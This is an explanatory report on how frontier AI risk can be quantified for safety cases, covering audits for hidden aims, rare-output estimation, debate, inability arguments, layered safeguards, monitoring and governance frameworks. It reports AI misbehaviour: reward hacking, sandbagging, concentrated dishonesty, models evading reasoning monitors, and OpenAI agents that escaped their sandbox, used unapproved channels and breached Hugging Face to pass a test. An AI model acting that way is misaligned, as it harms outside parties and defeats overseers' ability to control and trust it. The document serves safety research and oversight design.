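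Current methods only partly explain how models produce their answers. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to trace some of the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. They found that a model writing a rhyming poem chose the rhyming word in advance and wrote the line to end with it. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only part of the model's computation. In 2026, other researchers intervened on individual neurons to try to separate a model's stated awareness of being tested from its tendency to refuse requests.

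Findings like these can show that a model contains a certain mechanism, but a safety case usually needs to show that something is absent, such as a hidden aim. Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 comes closer to measuring this. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show how much inspecting the weights contributed.

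Experiments of this kind could estimate an audit's detection rate, the probability that it finds a hidden aim if there is one. If an audit never flags a safe model and has a detection rate of D, a clean result is 1/(1 − D) times as probable for a safe model as for one with a hidden aim. The researcher who estimated the evidence needed to rule out scheming wanted a ratio of about 13, which would require a detection rate of at least 92 per cent.

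Three successes in three attempts show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the detection rate is above 37 per cent. At that rate, a clean audit gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. To show a rate of 92 per cent, auditors would need to find planted aims in about 38 models in a row, which is expensive but possible. Showing that planted aims resemble those a model might acquire by accident is harder, since accidental aims could be better hidden or expressed in ways that auditors do not expect.

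In 2026, Barrett and colleagues advised decision-makers to assume that nobody can inspect or list all the goals a model has learned. They wrote that the necessary interpretability techniques did not yet exist and that tests of behaviour would be inadequate. They also thought the assumption needed more theoretical support before anyone could rely on it for future systems.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

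A developer who cannot read a model's goals may still be able to use its internal numbers to estimate how often it will produce a particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined low probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model would produce an unwanted output, given a population of inputs and a formal test for that output. For the rarest outputs, sampling almost always gives a count of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

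They studied a simple version in which the model always chooses its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) and the unwanted output is one particular token. Some of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the model produce that token. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. A safety case that used this estimate would treat a failed search as evidence of perfect safety.

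Another of their methods works with activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand real activations produce a million combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if none of the originals did. The method treats the two parts as independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that its preparation of the data removes correlation without guaranteeing independence. In practice, the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

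Parulekar and Liu offer an alternative that divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ could consist of nine stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before. The method starts with a population of activations and discards those furthest from producing the token. It copies the survivors, shifts the copies slightly and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage. The copies come from a statistical description of typical activations, so any error in this description affects the estimate.

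They tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers and on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the combination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the combination method could do better because it erred on the high side. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. For a safety case, an estimate that is reliably too high may be better than one that is closer on average but sometimes too low.

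In earlier evaluations, Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who needs the estimate could not make that adjustment, because they do not have the true probability. Parulekar and Liu use the true values only to score the results.

If this approach worked for frontier models, it would give a failure rate per input, possibly far lower than sampling can measure. So far, the evidence comes from tiny models and single tokens. A harmful answer usually consists of many tokens, and deciding whether it is harmful requires the formal test that Wu and Hilton take as given. Like a sampled rate, the estimate applies only to the population of inputs the developer chose.

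### Arguments from the training method

A developer might argue that a model is safe because its training would not have produced an unsafe one. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched such a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They considered the risk that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results that its human supervisors could not check.

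The sketch relies on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Finding a flaw in a complicated argument is hard for a person, but judging a flaw that someone else points out may be easier. If so, a dishonest debater should usually lose to an opponent that exposes the dishonesty, so training should favour honesty.

The safety case makes four main claims. The first is that the agent has become good at debate, and the second is that being good at debate means it is mostly honest. The third is that it will not become much less honest after deployment, because training continues on the work it does. The fourth is that the company uses it where a few errors do not cause serious harm.

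All four claims need support that does not yet exist. The claim that the agent is good at debate requires assurance that training explored enough of its possible strategies, because an agent that deliberately avoided certain arguments might never be corrected for them. The link between winning and honesty is a theoretical claim about an idealised game. A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the error. Human judges also make mistakes that a capable debater could learn to exploit. The researchers presented the sketch partly to identify such open problems.

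If the premises held, the argument would support a limit on how often the agent is dishonest, averaged over its work. The claim about error tolerance is then needed to get from this average to a probability of harm. Suppose that on average at most one result in 1,000 is dishonest, the agent produces 1,000 results, and serious harm requires at least 50 dishonest ones. If each result were dishonest independently at random, reaching 50 would be practically impossible. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could behave honestly on most occasions and concentrate its dishonesty on one. Without assuming independence, the average shows only that the chance of 50 or more dishonest results is at most 1 in 50. If a single well-placed falsehood were enough to cause serious harm, the average would give no useful limit on the chance of harm over those 1,000 results.

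### Making understanding part of the decision

Whichever approach a developer uses, someone has to understand the result well enough to act on it. Barrett and colleagues (2026) propose making a check of that understanding an explicit part of safety decisions, using two documents. An Understanding Basis extends the safety case with reasons to think that the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It identifies simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful, and it compares the case with knowledge from other fields. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker explains what they understand themselves, what they trust others to understand, and why that trust is justified.

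The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to follow, explain and challenge the reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, and say how the reasoning might need revising. Some exercises would test this by having the decision-maker defend the case without AI help, or find the mistake in a plausible but flawed AI-written argument. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand. They may leave a gap if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to make the decision.

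Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to use DeepMind's safety case about scheming as part of its own, but found that it did not apply to RobotCorp. The case relied on oversight arrangements inside Google that customers do not get with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

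The team responded by widening the system it was analysing to include checks on the agent's code, changes to help the robots withstand bad code, and a way to withdraw faulty software. It also replaced the original decision, whether to deploy the agent, with a less critical one about whether to invest in developing these controls and gathering evidence. The team's attempt to justify its understanding changed both the design and the question, which Barrett and colleagues regard as the main benefit.

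The trial did not produce a credible number. RobotCorp's safety case set a target of 1 in 10,000, but the team recorded that it had not derived this figure or assessed its confidence in it. The controls did not exist yet, so there was no evidence of how well they worked. The team also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, so nobody knows whether people who pass such tests make better decisions.

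Even if the method worked, it would not supply a failure rate. It could help a reviewer judge how likely the argument is to be sound by showing which steps someone understands and which are taken on trust. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker may find it useful just to learn that nobody understands the most advanced systems well enough.

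## Evidence from inability, layered safeguards and operating records

A developer who cannot explain a model's behaviour can still argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, that safeguards around it would stop the damage, or that it has run for a long time without causing any. Each argument can support a numerical risk estimate, but the estimate stops being valid if the model, its attackers or its surroundings change enough. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became unable to argue that one of its models was too weak to do serious damage, and had a serious security incident with others. It has published details of both.

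### From an attacker to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues later used for their confidence calculations. Goemans and colleagues consider inability the simplest and best-understood kind of safety argument, and they note that developers already relied on it, sometimes implicitly.

The case begins with a risk model made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for AI systems as for people, which is not always true.

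Testers can't let the system attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks that are practical to run and should track the real skill. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must retrieve a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. A computer can grade these, because the solver either retrieves the string or doesn't. The developer also needs to know how people of different skill levels score on the same tasks. After running the tests, it must argue that they brought out everything the system can do, which includes ruling out deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

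In this template, a system "cannot uplift" a non-expert if the non-expert using it still performs below the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 10 per cent of the tasks, non-experts with the system solve 25 per cent, and apprentices solve 40 per cent. The claim that the system cannot uplift non-experts holds, although it more than doubled their score. The test may also be too small to support the claim. If the 25 per cent comes from 10 successes in 40 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 41 per cent, which just includes the apprentices' level.

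Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument can fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know the easiest route to harm. A state may also have better training examples than the evaluators and use them to bring out abilities the evaluators missed. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds as one remedy. A low threshold also makes the argument stop holding before the system becomes dangerous, which gives the developer time to prepare a new argument.

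The template does not quantify risk. Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal threshold, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they thought that linking test scores to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Each claim in the template is also either true or false, with no probability attached. Goemans and colleagues proposed adding probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues then tried.

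Applying the zero-failure bound to inability evidence gives a limit on how often the system succeeds at the proxy tasks, but not on what better elicitation would bring out. If the tasks are a good guide to real attacks, the developer can also claim that the system adds nothing to the existing risk. This would greatly simplify a risk model, because the extra harm from AI is the harm that would occur without it multiplied by the proportional increase that AI causes. If that increase is zero, the developer doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers.

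However, tests can show only that the increase is small. If they cannot rule out an increase of up to 5 per cent, the extra harm could be 5 per cent of a baseline that nobody has measured. The template also considers only the attacker's skill, so a system that works no better than a novice but never stops working would pass the test. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI might make attacks larger or more frequent.

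### How the inability argument lapsed at OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability tests were enough because existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as people irreversibly losing control of AI. It added that much more capable models might require different arguments. In 2026, a leading developer reached the point where arguments from capability tests were no longer enough for cyberattacks, a risk AISI did not mention in that passage.

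OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on severe risks, sets a High and a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, which amounts to claiming that they could do neither. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at that level.

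Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it against a web browser and an operating system, both well protected, and it worked out successful attacks on both. The definition requires success against "many" systems, so OpenAI's conclusion also involved some judgement.

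The inability argument lapsed on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out. The company did not conclude that the capability was present until 1 September, so for 25 days it had neither an inability argument nor a finding of danger. It extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and delayed parts of the model's development.

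Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot take a model offline after publishing its weights, because people can copy and redistribute them. An inability argument for such a model has to cover every improvement that users might make to it after release, since the model will stay in use even if the argument no longer holds.

### Layers that guard against the same harm

If a model is capable of causing a harm, its developer can still argue that safeguards prevent it from doing so. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers that screen how people use it, and searches for abuse afterwards. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried five times would have a 36 per cent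 chance of succeeding at least once. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the classifiers and the searches for abuse.

Suppose that one layer misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and another misses 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss 2 per cent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the answer can be anywhere in a range that statisticians call the Fréchet bounds, which Srivastava recommends using unless a developer has demonstrated independence:

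max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If one layer misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and another misses 20 per cent, between 0 and 10 per cent will get past both. The share is 0 if the layers never miss the same request, and 10 per cent if every request that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so that the weaker layer adds nothing. Out of a million harmful requests, 20,000 would get through if the layers failed independently, compared with 100,000 in the worst case.

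Failures can overlap heavily even if the layers share no parts. Suppose one harmful request in ten is unusually well disguised. The better layer misses 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10 per cent overall. The weaker layer misses 90 per cent of the disguised requests and 12 per cent of the rest, or about 20 per cent overall. If their misses are otherwise independent, both layers miss about 8 per cent of all requests, four times the 2 per cent expected under full independence, because the same requests are difficult for both.

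Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is evidence that this happens with real software. Separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions' failures still overlapped. The experiment involved conventional programs, so it does not show how strongly failures of the safeguards around a language model are related. But it does show that a developer cannot assume two safeguards are independent just because different people built them. Safeguards that share training data may be even less independent.

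The assumption that layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. Five layers that each miss 10 per cent of requests would together miss 1 in 100,000 if they were independent. Without that assumption, a developer can claim only that together they miss no more than 1 in 10. Engineers can multiply failure figures in the special case where a tested system runs alongside a simple verified one, but classifiers and refusals are too complex for this.

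A developer can avoid the question by testing all the layers together. To support the 2 per cent figure at 95 per cent confidence, it would need at least one layer to stop each of 149 harmful requests in a row, a test that is easy to arrange. To support 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 such requests in a row. The requests also have to be as difficult as those that real attackers will send.

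A small test of a single safeguard may justify only a much weaker claim than the raw results suggest. Srivastava gives a hypothetical case in which 12 out of 40 failures lead to harm without a safeguard and 1 out of 80 with it. The observed rate falls from 30 to 1.25 per cent, a 24-fold reduction. But he recommends dividing the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it, which shows only about a 2.4-fold reduction.

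Testing layered safeguards gives a miss rate for the attacks in the test. That rate is no longer valid when the model or a safeguard changes, or when attackers learn. Srivastava notes that attackers respond to the controls they meet, so a result holds only for the level of effort and the version that testers tried.

### Layers with separate duties

Some safety layers do different jobs and cannot serve as backups for each other. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers for AI agents that act in the world. Their example is a care robot that a language model sends to residents' rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer checks that its plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. Another checks that the robot is allowed to operate in the surroundings, and would block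 a visit to a room where staff are carrying out a clinical procedure. A third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves. The researchers argue that no single check could do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

They assume, for illustration, that the layers do their jobs 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time. The robot is safe only if all three hold, so the doubts add up:

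1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77

This is the sum of doubts rule, and it guarantees at least 77 per cent however the failures are related. If the layers were independent, the figure would be 78.7 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues also consider a favourable case in which the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. The later layers then hold 94 and 96 per cent of the time, which raises the figure to 85.7 per cent.

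| Arrangement | If failures are independent | If nobody knows how failures are related |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers guard against the same harm and miss 10 and 20 per cent of cases | Both miss 2 per cent | Both miss 0 to 10 per cent |
| Three layers have separate duties and hold 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time | All hold 79 per cent of the time | All hold 77 to 90 per cent of the time |

When layers have separate duties, their independence hardly matters for the guarantee, because the weakest layer limits the result. If the second layer's figure fell to 75 per cent, the guarantee would fall to 62 per cent, and raising the other two layers to 99 per cent would bring it back only to 73 per cent. A developer therefore has to determine whether its layers have separate duties before combining their figures, because multiplying the miss rates of such layers would make the system look far safer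 than it is.

Bensalem and colleagues offer another lower limit, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. With a rate of 2 per cent for each pair, it gives 83 per cent. Their exact figure for the same inputs is 82.6 per cent, so 83 per cent cannot be a lower limit. The formula counts a run in which all three layers fail as safe. The error is small here, but it concerns the event they worry about most, a fault in the shared language model that makes every layer fail at once.

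Monitoring systems often combine layers in sequence, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model, which passes the serious ones to an investigating agent. An alert reaches a person only if every stage passes the case on. Three stages that each pass on 95 per cent of real problems would together catch between 85 and 95 per cent of them.

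OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged traffic to the next stage, which can be used to estimate the detectors' miss rate. If reviewers found three problems in that sample, the detectors would have missed an estimated 60 in total, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 175. The estimate would leave out any problem that the reviewing model also missed.

Bensalem and colleagues note that developers have to re-estimate the figures for their safeguard layers after replacing the underlying model. An agent's steps also depend on each other, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly, and Bensalem and colleagues consider this an open problem.

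### What an operating record can show

An operating record comes from actual use, so the developer does not have to argue that tests resemble use. If a system completes three million tasks without causing harm, the zero-failure bound rules out a harm rate above one in a million tasks. The bound applies to future use only if somebody would have noticed any harm, and if future tasks, users and models are like those in the record.

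A single incident shows that a type of harm is possible but gives little information about its rate. If a developer has one serious incident in a year, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate runs from about one in 40 years to between five and six a year. Near misses are more common, so they can reveal a trend sooner. If a company has 50 near misses a year and about one in a hundred leads to harm, it can expect harm about once in two years. But a larger share of near misses may lead to harm with a more capable model.

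An incident in July 2026 illustrates most of these difficulties. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, communicated through unapproved channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

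#### Warnings that nobody recognised

Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before they first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. An OpenAI team saw such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know its significance. They closed the known weaknesses and the tests resumed. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Before July, OpenAI could have truthfully reported that no agent of this kind had broken into an outside company, but that would have been misleading because it left out the near misses.

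Even the record of harm was wrong for several days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these hacking tests, so the absence of alerts from them was not evidence of safety.

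#### Why a new model or use weakens the record

OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication by its agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Its investigation also found that training may have reinforced this behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A clean record from early in that run would have understated the rate of such communication at the end.

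A long record of good behaviour on tasks that an agent can solve is also weak evidence of how it will behave when a task seems impossible. The hacking test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their unapproved channel. The agents shared discoveries and copied each other's goals, which undermines the assumption that each run is an independent trial. A thousand runs in contact with each other may provide little more evidence than a few independent ones.

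OpenAI also ran the tests with reduced safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. After testing this retrospectively, the company believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the public products' record came from a different system than the one that failed, and neither system's record could be used to estimate the other's failure rate.

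Srivastava proposes a register that records what each piece of evidence depends on. Under its default settings, a major change to a critical dependency invalidates the result, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch requires only a review. These settings are illustrative, and he acknowledges that the scheme does not track how small changes accumulate. A developer that patches a model every week could pass every review and, by the end of the year, be relying on evidence from a very different model.

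A developer might instead count only part of the old model's record. If it counted a tenth of three million harm-free tasks towards the new model, the record would support a harm rate below 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. But without a theory of how the two models differ, the developer has no good reason to choose a tenth rather than a half or a thousandth.

### Replaying a known incident

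After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity" (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*). Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

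A replay is a useful minimum check, because nobody should trust new monitors that miss the incident that prompted them. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the people who expanded the system already knew what had happened. In August, OpenAI reported that it had improved a monitor's ability to find the behaviours in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". The October replay may have used other monitors, but their designers had the same hindsight. A monitor could pass the replay by recognising only this incident, without being able to recognise misbehaviour in general.

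The replay is also a single case. Even if the designers had known nothing about the incident, one detection in one attempt would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the detection rate is above 5 per cent. The replay doesn't measure false alarms either. A monitor that raised an alert on every run would have passed, but responders would soon have learned to ignore it.

The replay also could not test what people would have done with the alert. In May, a team saw the activity, but the company did not act on its significance. OpenAI has since changed its procedure, and according to Help Net Security, teams are now expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false. That rule might well have stopped the agents, but the replay cannot show how they would have reacted, because recorded agents cannot respond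 to an intervention.

In a blind test, people who did not build the monitors would plant new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs without warning the responders. They would count the cases caught, the false alarms and the time until someone intervened. To show at 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 90 per cent of planted cases, the system would have to catch 29 in a row. Srivastava recommends testing human reviewers in a similar way, with planted errors at a realistic workload, before counting them as a safeguard. The measured detection rate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, and would no longer hold once the monitors or the monitored model changed substantially.

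OpenAI's monitors also detected a real escape in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody could have designed the monitors around that event and a person had to respond to it. But a count of such successes leaves out any escape that nobody noticed, so it cannot by itself give a detection rate. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and strengthened the containment, so any later escape would be from a system that this record does not cover.

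## How developers and regulators decide without a credible number

Companies have to decide whether to train, use and release a model before anyone can defend a numerical estimate of the risk. They compare the model's abilities with thresholds set in advance, add safeguards when it reaches one, and ask senior staff to judge whether those safeguards are enough. Each decision still needs a standard of proof and someone responsible for meeting it.

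### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer could require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is an ability, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help, at which a developer has to add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

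They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because these concern the harm itself. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so allocate its safety effort consistently. Setting the limit in advance also prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever estimate it obtained is acceptable.

Risk estimates are the obstacle because they rest on the same scarce data and expert guesses as other risk models of AI. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues would use tests of a model's abilities to trigger the safeguards because those tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

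Suppose a regulator tolerates one extra attack in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, and believes that ten groups each try once a year. To stay within that limit, AI can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.5 percentage points. If experts think that a model gives this much help once it solves 60 per cent of a certain set of tasks, the developer can set its capability threshold there, or at 40 per cent to leave a margin. At release, the developer only has to check the model's score, without estimating the number of attackers again.

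The estimate can still be wrong. If 100 groups are trying to carry out an attack, a model just below the threshold could add one attack every two years, ten times the limit. But the estimate is made before a particular release depends on it, and outsiders can criticise it then.

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggests is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it lets the company decide which estimates to distrust. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies already have an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. Another remedy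 is to have separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack, so that none controls the total.

Even with better estimates, developers and regulators would still have to choose a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a frontier model, 10⁻⁷ a year, lies within that range, which extends to limits 10,000 times stricter. Regulators have mostly copied each other's limits, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits for AI, because companies now implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model.

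### The standards of proof in force

#### OpenAI's capability levels

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". A model with a Critical capability must meet the same standard during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

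OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has met the standard. "Sufficiently" has no number attached, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether it did. Reaching a capability level also does not prevent release. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI released that met High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

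OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The third condition requires a judgement about total risk, the kind of estimate that capability levels were supposed to make unnecessary.

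#### The European Union and the American states

The EU's AI Act requires measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models that are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability, as Koessler and colleagues quote it. The Code of Practice for such models sets out how a provider can comply. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it complies in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

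OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI has to judge that the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". It documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. If a model's risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't release it until further safeguards lower the risk. OpenAI writes that it estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the published tiers describe abilities without giving probabilities.

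OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it also says that some evaluations help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Taken strictly, a lower bound can never rule out a higher ability, so the company has to decide how far below the threshold a test result must be. It describes that decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI itself decides whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. When it cannot, it has in some cases treated the model as having crossed it, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

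Tests that assign models to risk tiers can fail for loss of control. At the highest of the three tiers, monitoring a model and its written reasoning cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control, so the tests meant to place a model in that tier might miss it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

California's law and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard. Neither duty by itself requires a company to prove that a model is safe. The company has to describe its own standard, and critics or officials have to find the cases where the company fell short of it.

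#### Anthropic's qualitative arguments

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific abilities to specific safety measures. Koessler and colleagues quote its aim of detecting improvements that would increase risk "past an unacceptable threshold". The policy's third version relies on qualitative arguments, which the company sets out in Risk Reports. Readers can examine the reasoning, but the company still judges whether it is good enough.

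Qualitative arguments become harder to make as models improve. In an earlier sketch of possible safety cases, Anthropic imagined a model whose developer could no longer rule out that it was able both to cause a catastrophe and to deliberately fail tests and undermine monitoring. The developer might have circumstantial evidence that the model is not deceptive, but it could not simply argue that the model lacks these abilities. It would have to argue that its safeguards are adequate or that it knows the model's aims.

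### What OpenAI asks of a training run

Most of these rules apply when a company is about to release a model, but the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

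The guidelines cover three kinds of technical measure. The Indian Express reports that, for alignment, developers should use AI agents and manual reviews to find flawed training tasks, and penalise models that exploit them. They should also track whether models recognise tests and decide how much test recognition should block the run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide the rest.

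For containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) using versions of the model in training. They should also test every service the model could reach and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. For monitoring, they should run a live system that catches a high share of misaligned actions. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

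Only some of these measures produce numbers, and none produces a probability of harm. A developer can measure how often a model writes that it is being tested, but if the developer keeps adjusting the training until that rate falls below the blocking level, the model may only have learned to stop writing it. Hiding the reasoning from graders reduces that risk but may not remove it, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to its system card.

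The review procedure does more to make up for the missing number. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case's content, and the company prepares a plan to pause all affected training if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case.

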